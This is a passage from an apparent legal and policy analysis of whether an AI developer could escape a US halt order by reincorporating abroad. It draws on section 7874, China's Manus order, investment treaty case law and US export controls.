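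According to AsiaOne, the rules still covered Shein because third-party suppliers in China make most of its products. That explains how Shein met the operational condition but not the financial one, since an independent supplier's revenue is not Shein's. Shein may have met the financial condition through its own Chinese subsidiaries, or the commission may have relied on substance over form. Shein chose to file, so no court had to decide whether the rules covered it.

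The fines also don't explain why Shein complied. The maximum for a company that fails to file is 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, which is trivial beside a $1.7 billion share sale. The rules gave Beijing a legal reason to object, but Shein had more to fear from losing the government's goodwill, because its suppliers and many of its staff were in China.

The most useful part of Article 15 for a halt statute is that it counts managers by citizenship as well as residence. After Move 2, American executives living in State F would still count toward treating the company as American. The financial condition would need changing, because a research laboratory may have little revenue, rent its computers and give its model weights almost no value in its accounts. Congress could count research staff and computing power instead. It would also have to count branches, because Article 15 relies on locally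 registered companies and a developer that converts under section 390 may leave none in the United States.

China also requires the foreign company to designate a main domestic business as responsible for the filing. An equivalent American rule would give officials a company in the United States that they could serve with legal papers and fine. The listing rules govern share sales, not research. China's 2026 order against Manus, an AI company that had also moved to Singapore, did not concern a listing.

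The table applies the current tax rule and American versions of the other two rules. It assumes that the foreign merger partner has no American shareholders.

| | Section 7874 | 20% American stake | Test like Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | American | American | American |
| Moves 1 and 2 together | American | American | American while most of the business stays in California |
| Merger leaving old shareholders 75% | Foreign, with a penalty | American (52.5%) | Probably American |
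| Merger leaving old shareholders 55% | Foreign | American (38.5%) | Depends on how much of the merged business is in the United States |
| Move 3, existing shareholders receive the 51% | Foreign | American | Foreign if the laboratory and its managers are in State F |
| Move 3, State F investors buy the 51% | Foreign | American (49%) | Foreign if the laboratory and its managers are in State F |

Section 7874 misses Move 3 because a research unit is not "substantially all" of the Delaware company's property.

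### A continuity clause for a halt statute

A halt statute could treat a foreign company as American if it has taken over an American developer's business and has largely the same owners. Congress enacted section 7874 in October 2004 but applied it to deals completed after 4 March 2003. A halt statute could likewise cover any developer that was American on the day the bill was introduced. A company that converted in February, while officials were still drafting an order for 1 March, would still be covered. Congress could not criminalize research done before the statute, but it could treat the converted company as American from then on and punish later work.

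The trigger should be wider than in tax law and include a conversion, which is not a transfer under Delaware law, as well as the transfer of any unit that does the kind of work the order forbids. Under that definition, the spin-off in Move 3 would be American, because the Delaware company and its shareholders together own all of it. If State F investors bought 51%, the old owners would keep only 49%.

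A threshold of 60% would be better than 80%, because a developer worth $300 billion would then need to merge with a partner worth more than $200 billion to escape the rule. A lower threshold would be safer, but it would begin to cover ordinary mergers in which the American company is the smaller partner. Congress could adapt the tax rule's ten-year penalty for companies just under the threshold. They would be treated as foreign, but the old American business would be forbidden to send them model weights or code.

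A halt statute should count all the former shareholders together, including foreigners, and selling shares to new investors should not reduce their percentage. Section 7874 excludes shares sold in a public offering connected with the deal from the ownership calculation. If the example company makes Move 1 and at the same time sells new investors 30% of the State F company, the old shareholders hold 70% of all the shares but 100% of those that count. AI developers raise much of their capital privately, so a halt statute should treat private sales the same way. It could also copy section 7874's presumption that acquisitions within two years before or after the ownership threshold is met are part of one plan, which would stop a developer from leaving in stages.

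A continuity-of-ownership test would still miss a cash sale. If a State F buyer bought the whole developer for cash and kept the same researchers and models, the old shareholders would own nothing and the company would be foreign. Congress could add a test based on staff and code, but that would treat a company as American even if its owners, managers and laboratories were all abroad, and other states would have good reason to reject that. A ban on transferring the weights before the sale would be easier to defend.

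The exception for real moves is the hardest part to adapt. Tax law treats a departed company as foreign if it has a quarter of its business in the new country, because the rule was meant to stop moves that exist only on paper. But a developer that builds a large laboratory in State F is the kind of company Congress would worry about. The exception should therefore cover companies that really moved before the look-back date. It should cover later moves only if the company goes to a country with an equivalent halt or gets American consent.

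### Whether other states would accept it

The main objection to a deeming rule is that it binds only the courts of the state that enacts it, and international law does not let a state enlarge its jurisdiction just by redefining a word. Section 7874 provides that no American treaty, past or future, exempts a company from its rule. American courts must therefore apply the section even if it conflicts with a treaty, but the United States remains responsible under international law for any breach.

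Defenders of a halt clause would reply that section 7874 has been in force for more than twenty years and that other governments have largely tolerated it. This argument has some merit. The rule claims tax on the worldwide income of companies that other states regard as their own, but it has not caused anything like the pipeline dispute of 1982. It also rests on a real link to the United States, since the business was American and its owners have hardly changed. The Dutch judge in the Sensor case left room for a rule against companies that Americans set up abroad to evade American law.

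Yet states' tolerance of a tax rule is weak evidence that they would tolerate a halt. Companies know the 80% threshold in advance and usually stay below it, so other governments have had few occasions to object. When two states do tax the same income, a credit for foreign tax can remove much of the conflict, and the company can keep operating in both countries. No similar remedy exists for a developer that one state orders to stop and another wants to continue. State F might ignore an American tax bill sent to a company in its territory, but would be much less likely to ignore an American order to close a laboratory there.

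## China's order against Manus after its move to Singapore

In April 2026 China ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to reverse its purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore the year before. Several law firms concluded that an AI company cannot escape Chinese regulation by moving its headquarters. But the order did not require Manus to stop its work or return to China, so it is a weaker precedent for a halt order than it first appears.

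### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an essay by a Chinese disputes lawyer, gives the fullest chronology. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was established in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the first version of Manus. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A separate company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up in Singapore around 2023, and Google's app store lists it as Manus's developer.

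Manus launched in March 2025 as a general-purpose agent, software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. That spring the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and a Benchmark partner joined the board.

In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. KrASIA reported that Manus closed most of its Chinese operations and laid off dozens of people. Access to advanced chips was a major reason for the move, and a Singapore headquarters also made it easier for American funds to invest in the company. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

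On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

China's Commerce Ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would help assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment. In March the authorities called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two could no longer leave the country. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials advised them to stay but imposed no formal exit ban, and Chambers follows this account. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

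On 27 April the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The office belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this the first time China used these powers to undo a completed deal.

Meta had said in March that the deal met all legal requirements, but it complied with the order. It cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August. Some users then lost access to their accounts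 for about two days while Manus deleted the data they had generated since the sale. Cheng's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that they could back up the data first and restore it afterwards. The founders resumed control on 1 September.

Three early Chinese investors, the internet company Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund, bought Manus back from Meta for about $2 billion. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Manus's annual recurring revenue at $400 million to $500 million by June, partly thanks to Meta's advertising system. The buyers paid roughly what Meta had paid, though revenue had at least quadrupled since Meta's purchase. The order was meant to restore the position before the sale, but the resulting buyback made Tencent the largest shareholder.

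### The Foreign Investment Security Review Measures

China issued the order under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since January 2021, which cover foreign investment in China that may affect national security. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a guide by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, such investment can be direct or indirect, and includes starting a new project or business in China, buying shares or assets of a domestic enterprise, and investing by other means.

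Investors must file in advance if the deal involves the defence sector, or if it would give them control of a business in another important field, such as information technology. An investor has control if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It holds more than 50% of the equity.
- It holds less, but has enough votes to materially influence shareholder or board decisions.
- It can otherwise materially influence the target's business decisions, personnel, finances or technology.

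Material influence is a lower threshold than the Iran sanctions rules' test of control by other means. Meta bought all of Manus, so it would have met either standard.

The three stages of a review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special circumstances. The office can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Parties may change or withdraw a deal during the review, but they cannot challenge the final decision in court.

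China had other laws to choose from. Zhou thinks the transfer of Manus's technology may have needed an export licence. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) is more doubtful that a licence was needed, because China's list of controlled technologies does not specifically cover AI agents or large language models. Chambers says the controls on AI interaction interfaces apply only to technology designed for Chinese or minority languages. O'Melveny points out that the export and data rules gave officials no power to undo a purchase, and that the competition regulator would have had to publish its reasons.

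The Measures apply to investment in China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Because the Measures include indirect investment, they would cover the purchase if the Singapore company still owned or controlled a business in China. Accounts conflict on whether it did. Morgan Lewis says the original Chinese company had been dissolved, while KrASIA reported when covering the move that Butterfly Effect was still based in China. If a Chinese company remained in the group, the order was a fairly ordinary use of the Measures. Otherwise, China must have treated the technology's origin as enough, or treated the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single transaction. The published text of the decision does not settle this.

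The text of the order is one sentence long. It gives no reasons and refers to a "project" without naming a company. O'Melveny and Chambers both suggest that China chose the word to look past the Singapore company to the business behind it. They may be right, but one word is weak evidence. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project", so the project there is the acquisition. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, restates the decision without using the word.

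### Manus under the three tests

Manus's founders moved its headquarters to Singapore (Move 2) and shifted the business to a Singapore company, which is the kind of transfer in Move 3. Manus did not reincorporate (Move 1), because the Singapore company already existed.

| | Incorporation | Seat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | China for the Beijing company, Singapore for the other | China | Uncertain, because the full shareholdings are not public |
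| December 2025, before the sale | Singapore | Singapore | Uncertain |
| April 2026, under Meta | Singapore | Singapore, or the United States if Meta's executives made the decisions | United States |
| September 2026, after the buyback | Singapore | Singapore, if the founders run it from there | Probably China, if the Chinese holdings are added together |

Press reports also mention a Cayman Islands holding company. If it existed, the group's top company was a Cayman national under the incorporation test.

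On the day of the order, Manus was not clearly Chinese under any of the tests. It is probably Chinese under the control test now, but only because the order forced Meta to sell and Chinese investors bought the company. Keeping the founders in Beijing could also have affected the seat test, because a court might have placed the company's headquarters in China if they had run it from there for long enough.

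### Where the technology came from

Lawyers explain the order by links that the three tests mostly ignore:

- **Technology.** Engineers developed much of it in China, and Morgan Lewis thinks officials also looked at how the intellectual property left the Chinese company.
- **Founders.** They are Chinese and had built their earlier businesses in China.
- **Data.** Zhou says the product reportedly depended on a large amount of data connected to China. No public finding shows that the company transferred data whose export China restricts.
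- **Staff.** The engineering team gained its expertise in China, although by December 2025 the company listed no employees there.

Morgan Lewis calls this approach "origin over domicile". It is the hardest test to avoid, because a company can move its staff and data but cannot change where its engineers first built the product. Under an origin test, the example company would still be American after every move, even if State F investors bought all of it for cash.

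An origin test would need a time limit, and nobody has proposed one. Developers replace their models and rewrite their code within a few years, so a laboratory that left in 2026 might have little of its original technology left by 2030. Products also have several origins. In 2025 Manus's agent relied partly on Anthropic's Claude models, so the United States could have made its own claim.

### How American investment rules classified Manus

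American rules on investment in China had already raised the question of whether Manus was Chinese. Since January 2025 the Treasury has prohibited Americans from making some investments in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing, and has required them to report others. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, has its principal place of business there, or if Chinese citizens and companies together hold at least half of its shares or votes. For the rules to cover Manus, it would also have to be doing one of the listed kinds of AI work, and it is debatable whether an agent that coordinates other companies' models qualifies.

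Manus had not yet moved its headquarters when Benchmark invested in the spring of 2025, so it was Chinese under the rules even if Benchmark bought shares in a Singapore or Cayman company. After the move, its status depended on who owned it, and the founders' shares counted as Chinese wherever the founders lived. The rules make an exception for an American buyer who buys out every Chinese holder, provided the company is then no longer Chinese. Meta's purchase of the whole company suited that exception, but China objected to a complete American takeover.

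Morgan Lewis says that before the order, investors could reasonably argue that a company which had cut its formal ties to China was outside the American rules. It thinks American officials may now cite China's intervention as evidence that such a company is still effectively Chinese. Officials could take that view as a matter of policy, but the definition does not depend on whether China claims authority over a company. It covers companies whose management the Chinese government can direct, and a veto over one sale gives China much less control than that. The buyback matters more, because an American fund that wants to invest in Manus today must work out whether Chinese holders own half of it.

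### Nationality or investment screening

The order can be read as treating Manus as still Chinese after its move to Singapore. Chambers suggests something similar, that the project's "regulatory nationality" survived the move. The Measures give this reading some support, since the buyer of a Singapore company is investing in China only if part of what it buys is still Chinese.

The other reading is that China screened an investment and used its hold over people within its territory, without claiming the company as a national. The official statements fit this better. The day after the order, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China reviews foreign investment under its laws (Zhao, 2026, *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case*). The state broadcaster CGTN described Manus as "Singapore-based". Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators denied that China wanted to stop companies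 from expanding abroad. China could also have gone further if it regarded Manus as its own national, but it gave the company no orders about its research, and former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while their founders were in China.

The screening explanation also accounts better for why the order worked. Chinese officials couldn't enforce it in California, but Morgan Lewis lists several ways to put pressure on the parties, including through the buyer's business in China, the founders' family ties there and any staff, data or customers the company still has in the country. Meta, the buyer, sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, and it got little help from the US government. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggests that Washington found it hard to protest because some American officials had also disliked the deal. A halt order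 against a developer in State F would probably meet much more resistance, since State F would want the research to continue.

Suppose an American company with no business in China buys a Chinese-founded developer that has no founders, staff or assets left there. If the developer kept its Chinese nationality when it moved, China would still claim the right to forbid the sale and could also order the developer to halt its research, and the developer would break Chinese law by refusing. If China's power instead came from screening investment and applying pressure, it would probably issue no order, because it would have no investment in China to review and nobody to pressure.

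In practice the parties could ignore China under either reading. The readings differ on whether doing so would be unlawful, which would matter to a founder who wanted to visit relatives in China or to a bank with a branch there. The Manus case cannot show which reading is right, because China had plenty of leverage over the founders and Meta regardless of its legal theory.

For an American halt order, the case is most relevant to the version of Move 3 in which State F investors buy 51% of the new company, because a government can order the buyer and seller to reverse that sale. Moves 1 and 2 involve no sale, so an order like China's would have nothing to reverse. Even in Move 3, reversing the sale would return the laboratory to American ownership but would not stop its research.

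### Chinese AI companies since the order

Chinese regulators have since put more pressure on companies that have not left. For years, Chinese start-ups raised foreign money through holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands, an arrangement known as a red-chip structure. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that the securities regulator now wants start-ups to list in Hong Kong through their mainland entities instead. Li's *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (2026) reports that by June, tighter scrutiny of foreign capital was forcing more companies to dismantle their offshore structures.

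Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is the most prominent AI company to follow. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Moonshot plans to close its Cayman holding company, buy back early investors' shares and have those investors reinvest in its main Chinese company. Its latest funding round reportedly valued it at about $50 billion, and it may list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

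Replacing Moonshot's Caymanian top company with a Chinese one is Move 1 in reverse. Moonshot's research and staff were already in China, so only the incorporation test gives a new result. The Manus order alone does not explain the change, because Moonshot needs a structure that regulators will approve for the listing. Investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland.

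Manus itself has apparently not gone as far. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). But 钛媒体's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* reported in July that Manus would continue to operate independently through its Singapore company, with Tencent as a minority shareholder.

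## What protection the new home state can give

Meta got little help from the US government when China ordered it to give up Manus. A developer that had moved to escape a halt order would expect more help from State F, which wants the research to continue. If the United States went on fining the company, State F could complain on its own behalf or take up the company's claim. The company might also be able to bring a claim directly, if a treaty between the two states allowed it.

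State F's own complaint would be that the United States was giving orders about lawful work on State F's territory. The European Community made a similar protest over the Siberian pipeline in 1982. This complaint does not depend on the developer's history, because State F itself is the injured party. But State F may be able to do no more than send a diplomatic note. The United States withdrew its general consent to cases in the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, so State F would need a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction.

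### Claims on the company's behalf

Through diplomatic protection, State F would bring a claim against the United States for the harm to the developer. The International Law Commission counts protests, negotiation, arbitration and court cases as diplomatic protection, but not the use of force. State F would have to show that the United States had broken international law, and the developer would normally have to seek a remedy in the American courts first.

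The developer could not require State F to help. The Commission's draft articles only recommend that a state consider protecting its nationals, and the court in *Barcelona Traction* called the state the "sole judge" of whether to do so. State F could drop the claim in return for, say, better access to American chips.

State F could claim for the developer only after Move 1, and only if Article 9 did not make the company American. Under Article 10 of the draft, the company would also need to have held State F's nationality continuously from the date of the injury to the day State F officially presented its claim. Continuity is presumed if the company had that nationality on both dates.

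The rule exists to stop injured people from seeking out a powerful state to press their claims. Edwin Parker, who decided disputed claims between the United States and Germany after the First World War, warned in 1925 that without it a strong nation might become a "claim agency" for foreigners who transferred their claims to its citizens or became citizens themselves. The rule is hard to reconcile with the traditional theory that a state is itself injured when its national is injured, since the state's injury would remain after the national changed nationality. The Commission kept the rule, though it acknowledges this problem and calls the theory a fiction.

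The Commission's example for companies is the *Orinoco Steamship* case. A British company with a claim against Venezuela transferred it to a successor incorporated in the United States, and the American government presented it to a claims commission that the United States and Venezuela had set up in 1903. The umpire, Barge, allowed the claim only because the treaty creating the commission permitted it. It would otherwise have failed because the injured company had been British.

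State F would face the same difficulty over the $300 million in penalties that the example company owed when it converted on 9 April. The United States had imposed them on its own company, so State F could not claim for them. A claim for the later penalties is more arguable. The Commission accepts that an injury can extend over time if it consists of several acts or one continuing act. The United States would describe the halt order as a single injury that began on 1 March, when the company was American, while State F would treat each day's fine as a separate act against a State F company. State F has the better argument if officials must decide on each fine, but the United States does if the fines accumulate automatically under the original order.

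### How Loewen lost its claim by becoming American

A company can also lose its claim by changing nationality later, as the Loewen Group did. In 1995 a Mississippi jury awarded $500 million against Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, in a commercial lawsuit. Loewen settled and then claimed against the United States under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. It went bankrupt during the arbitration and reorganised its business under an American company. Just before it ceased to operate, Loewen transferred the claim to a new Canadian company that the American company owned and that had no other assets.

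In 2003 the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over Loewen's claim because a claimant must keep its nationality until the case is decided. The *Decision on Respondent's Request for a Supplementary Decision* (ICSID, 2004) repeated that the obstacle was the transfer of the claim to a Canadian company that an American corporation owned and controlled.

The Commission rejected such a broad rule because a case can take many years and people may change nationality for innocent reasons. Article 10 ends a claim only if the company acquires the nationality of the state the claim is against, since that state would then be paying compensation to its own national.

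Suppose State F presents the developer's claim, the halt ends, and the developer converts back into a Delaware corporation to raise money. The claim then fails under both rules. The result is less clear in Move 3 if the Delaware company uses its right to buy back control of the State F laboratory. The laboratory is still a State F company, so Article 10 would let the claim continue, but the *Loewen* tribunal might have looked through to the American owner.

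### Investment treaties

Companies now seldom rely on diplomatic protection, because many investment treaties let them bring their own claims to arbitration. Castro Gonzalez (2026) explains in *The Relevance of the 2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* that a company can do this only if it is a national of a state party to the treaty and the treaty gives it a right to arbitrate.

These treaties protect investments by a national of one state in the territory of the other. After Move 1, the developer's offices and equipment in California could be an investment by a State F company in the United States, but its laboratory in State F could not. The developer might therefore have a claim if the United States seized its Californian assets to collect the fines, but would struggle to claim for a training run it had to abandon in State F. Even if it won, the tribunal would usually award money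 and leave the halt order in force.

Many treaties define a company's nationality by incorporation alone. The leading case is *Tokios Tokelės v Ukraine*, decided under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Tokios Tokelės, a publisher founded in Vilnius in 1989, said it had invested more than $6.5 million in its Ukrainian subsidiary. In 2002 it published a book favourable to the Ukrainian opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. The company alleged that Ukrainian officials then retaliated with tax investigations, lawsuits and seizures of documents.

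Ukrainians owned 99% of Tokios Tokelės, a Lithuanian company, and made up two-thirds of its management. Ukraine argued that the company was really a Ukrainian investor, with its headquarters in Ukraine and no substantial business in Lithuania. ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction*, which two of the three arbitrators supported in April 2004, rejected this argument. The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania covered "any entity" established in Lithuania under Lithuanian law. It used control only to extend coverage to companies from third countries, and the majority refused to use control to exclude Lithuanian companies.

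The majority also considered lifting the corporate veil. It read *Barcelona Traction* as suggesting that a tribunal might do so if a company had used its nationality to evade legal obligations, but Ukraine had not shown that this company had. The founders could hardly have chosen Lithuania to gain the treaty's protection, because the treaty came into force about six years after they formed the company.

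The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, disagreed in ICSID's *Dissenting Opinion*. He accepted that the company had done nothing improper but thought this was irrelevant. States had created ICSID arbitration to encourage investment across borders, and this dispute was "between the Ukrainian State and an Ukrainian investor". In Weil's view, two states could narrow ICSID's jurisdiction in their own treaty but could not extend it to disputes between a state and its own citizens.

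Weil was right about the purpose of the system, but the majority's approach is easier to apply and respects the definition that the two governments wrote. It would also be very favourable to the example company. If the treaty used incorporation alone, the Americans' 70% shareholding would not matter, just as the Ukrainians' 99% did not. Weil would probably have regarded the company as an American investor suing its own government.

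Other treaties are stricter, such as the agreement among Southeast Asian countries applied in *Yaung Chi Oo v Myanmar* (2003), which required both local incorporation and effective management. Under such a treaty, the developer would need both Move 1 and Move 2. Castro Gonzalez argues that tribunals should use the Commission's draft articles to fill gaps in treaties, which could bring in Article 9. Article 9 might help the United States where a treaty leaves nationality undefined, but it would do little where the treaty specifies incorporation. Castro Gonzalez also concedes that tribunals have rarely cited the articles.

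### The limit on moving to gain a claim

Tribunals let companies choose a nationality to get treaty protection, if they do so early enough. In 2005 and 2006 the American oil company ExxonMobil put a Dutch holding company above its interests in Venezuela, which had a treaty with the Netherlands. ExxonMobil was already in dispute with Venezuela over higher royalties and taxes. In 2007 Venezuela nationalised ExxonMobil's project.

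The tribunal in *Mobil v Venezuela* (2010) found that ExxonMobil had restructured to gain access to arbitration, and called that "a perfectly legitimate goal" for future disputes. It therefore agreed to hear the claim over the nationalisation. It refused to hear the dispute over royalties and taxes, because restructuring to bring an existing dispute to arbitration would abuse the treaty.

Philip Morris, the tobacco company, moved its Australian business too late to gain protection from an investment treaty. Australia's government announced on 29 April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. On 3 September, Philip Morris decided to transfer the business to a group company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. It completed the transfer in February 2011 and began arbitration against Australia on 21 November 2011, ten days before the packaging law received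 Royal Assent (Williams 2016, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*).

The arbitrators unanimously dismissed Philip Morris's case in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015). The award distinguishes two objections that governments often conflate. The first is that a tribunal normally has no jurisdiction if the company acquired its investment after the state adopted the measure. This objection failed because Philip Morris had acquired the business before Parliament passed the law. The second is that a claim is an abuse of rights if the company restructured to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute was foreseeable, even if the tribunal would otherwise have jurisdiction.

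The tribunal in *Pac Rim v El Salvador* had earlier required the dispute to be foreseeable "as a very high probability and not merely as a possible controversy". The *Philip Morris* tribunal required only a reasonable prospect that the state would adopt a measure that might lead to a claim. The difference could decide a case about a halt order. If Congress had a 40% chance of passing a halt bill when the developer left, the dispute would not have been highly probable, but a tribunal could easily find that there was a reasonable prospect of the bill passing.

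Philip Morris argued that the packaging law had been uncertain because Australia changed prime minister in June 2010 and then had a minority government. The tribunal replied that the government had never withdrawn its plan. If a weak parliamentary position made a law unforeseeable, minority governments would have less protection against these claims than majority ones.

The company also said that it had restructured for tax and other business reasons, but the people who made the decision did not testify, and the company produced no internal papers explaining the business case in detail. The tribunal concluded that the treaty claim was the "main and determinative, if not sole, reason" for the transfer. It also said that a restructuring justified independently of a claim would not normally be an abuse, so a developer with a real commercial reason to move should record that reason at the time.

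The tribunal said the threshold for finding abuse was high, but it did not require proof of bad faith. This is a sensible compromise, because dates and public announcements are easier to prove than an improper motive, which few companies write down.

### Denial-of-benefits clauses

Some treaties let a state refuse protection to a company that has little connection with the other state beyond its registration there. The wording of these clauses matters for a developer with American shareholders. In *Tokios*, an ICSID tribunal compared several of them. The treaty between the United States and Ukraine lets either state deny its benefits to a company from the other if nationals of a third country control the company and it has no substantial business where it is incorporated. The treaty between the United States and Argentina also covers companies controlled by the denying state's own nationals.

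After Move 1, a clause like Ukraine's would help the United States only if the Gulf fund controlled the company. A clause like Argentina's could help, but the United States would have to show that the scattered American shareholders' holdings amounted to control. Both clauses would stop applying once the developer had a substantial laboratory in State F.

*Pac Rim* shows that a denial-of-benefits clause can defeat a claim even when an objection based on abuse fails. A mining company with a Canadian parent converted from a Cayman company into a Nevada one, then brought a claim against El Salvador under a trade agreement with the United States. In 2012 the tribunal rejected the accusation of abuse but let El Salvador deny the agreement's benefits because the Nevada company had no substantial business in the United States.

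### Whether there is a treaty, and when the company moved

A developer would first have to check that State F has a suitable treaty with the United States. The United States has about forty bilateral investment treaties in force, mostly with developing and formerly communist countries. It has none with Britain, France, Germany, Japan or the United Arab Emirates. Its trade agreement with Singapore lets Singaporean investors bring claims against the United States. Canada would no longer be a good choice, since the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 gives Canadian investors no such right.

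The older friendship treaties with Germany, Japan and the Netherlands let one government take the other to the International Court of Justice, but they do not give the company a claim of its own. The American model investment treaty has a different obstacle, because since 2004 it has allowed each state to take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and the United States would certainly describe a halt order that way.

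The table assumes that the company makes Move 1, that it has ties to State F beyond its registration there, and that a suitable treaty is in force.

| When the company moves | State F's claim on its behalf | The company's own treaty claim |
|---|---|---|
| After the order of 1 March | Not for penalties before the move, and disputed for later ones | Outside the tribunal's jurisdiction for the order, and probably an abuse for later penalties |
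| After publication of a halt bill, but before the order | Available | An abuse if a halt was reasonably foreseeable and the company moved mainly for treaty protection |
| Years before any proposal | Available | Available, unless the United States can deny the treaty's benefits |

A company that moves after 1 March gains little even from a good treaty. If State F has no treaty by then, negotiating one later would not help with the order, because investment treaties do not normally apply to acts that predate them.

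The middle case depends on who published the bill. Australia's Senate had received a private member's bill on plain packaging in 2009, but the *Philip Morris* tribunal dated foreseeability from the government's announcement the next year and did not have to decide whether the earlier bill would have been enough. In the United States most bills never become law, so a proposal from two members of Congress, like the kill-switch bill of 2026, would be weaker evidence of foreseeability than a bill the President had promised to sign. Article 10 has no foreseeability test, so State F could still bring its own claim, though the United States might ask a court to apply the idea of abuse to that claim too.

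A developer that moved years earlier is in the best position, but the treaty may not last. American investment treaties usually protect existing investments for ten years after one side ends the treaty. Offices the company opened in California after the treaty ended would have no protection.

### Moving to escape regulation

Tribunals will disregard a change of nationality that a company made to gain a claim. International law has no equally settled rule against changing nationality to escape regulation. The *Philip Morris* award quotes a remark from *Aguas del Tunari v Bolivia* (2005) that companies commonly locate where they find "a beneficial regulatory and legal environment", and that this is legal unless a particular rule forbids it.

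A lawyer for the United States could cite the passage about evasion in *Barcelona Traction*, which the *Tokios* majority repeated, and the Dutch judge's similar remark in *Sensor*, although none of those decisions depended on the point. The lawyer could also argue that if a company may not change nationality to challenge a regulation, it should not be able to change it to avoid one.

The two situations differ, although the argument is attractive. After the tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim, the claimant was still a Hong Kong company and kept the Australian business. The arbitrators only refused to let it use a procedure that Australia and Hong Kong had created by agreement. To disregard the developer's move, a court would have to give the United States authority over a State F company, and State F has not agreed to that.

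Congress could still use the foreseeability test in American law, by treating a developer as American if it left after a halt had become reasonably foreseeable. A fixed look-back date would be simpler for officials to apply, but State F would find it harder to dismiss a foreseeability rule as arbitrary, because arbitrators have already used foreseeability to separate ordinary corporate planning from abuse.

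## Whether a frontier developer could leave the United States

The example company can become a State F corporation with a vote and a filing. But its research needs chips, money and model weights, and the United States can restrict all three whatever the company's nationality. Two essays published in 2026 conclude that the leading American AI developers are therefore unlikely to leave. That conclusion is probably right for a developer that wants to stay ahead of its American rivals, but a halt order would weaken part of the argument.

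### Why a developer might want to go

In an earlier note, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a large AI company might leave its home country to avoid regulation or the seizure of its property. Stein-Perlman did not expect ordinary American rules to drive companies out, because most AI products would stay legal under any likely regulation. A ban on development itself, which Stein-Perlman considered unlikely, would give them a stronger reason to leave. Stein-Perlman's tentative impression was that large American companies can mostly leave and large Chinese ones cannot.

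*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that an American developer probably couldn't move abroad to escape the government's control. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. If it kept renting computers from American cloud providers, the government could still cut off its access.

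### How the government could block a departure

Advanced chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. Taking a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if the owner keeps it, so the department could refuse a licence. Smuggling would hardly help, since smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need millions. The company would also struggle to buy new chips abroad, because chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, which the government could threaten to withhold from any manufacturer that supplied the company.

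For money and other property, the government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Redwood Research expects almost any relocation to involve such transactions. It thinks blocking an exit would be much easier than nationalising a company because the President can use either law without a new vote in Congress. Wilful violations of either law can carry up to 20 years in prison.

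These laws would also bind the companies that a departing developer relies on. An American cloud provider, bank or shipping firm that helped with a forbidden move would risk prosecution. Foreign banks that want to do business in the United States would avoid the developer too, and it might struggle even to pay salaries. According to the essay, employees could probably leave with their own money, but would be unlikely to compete with their former companies using only the knowledge in their heads.

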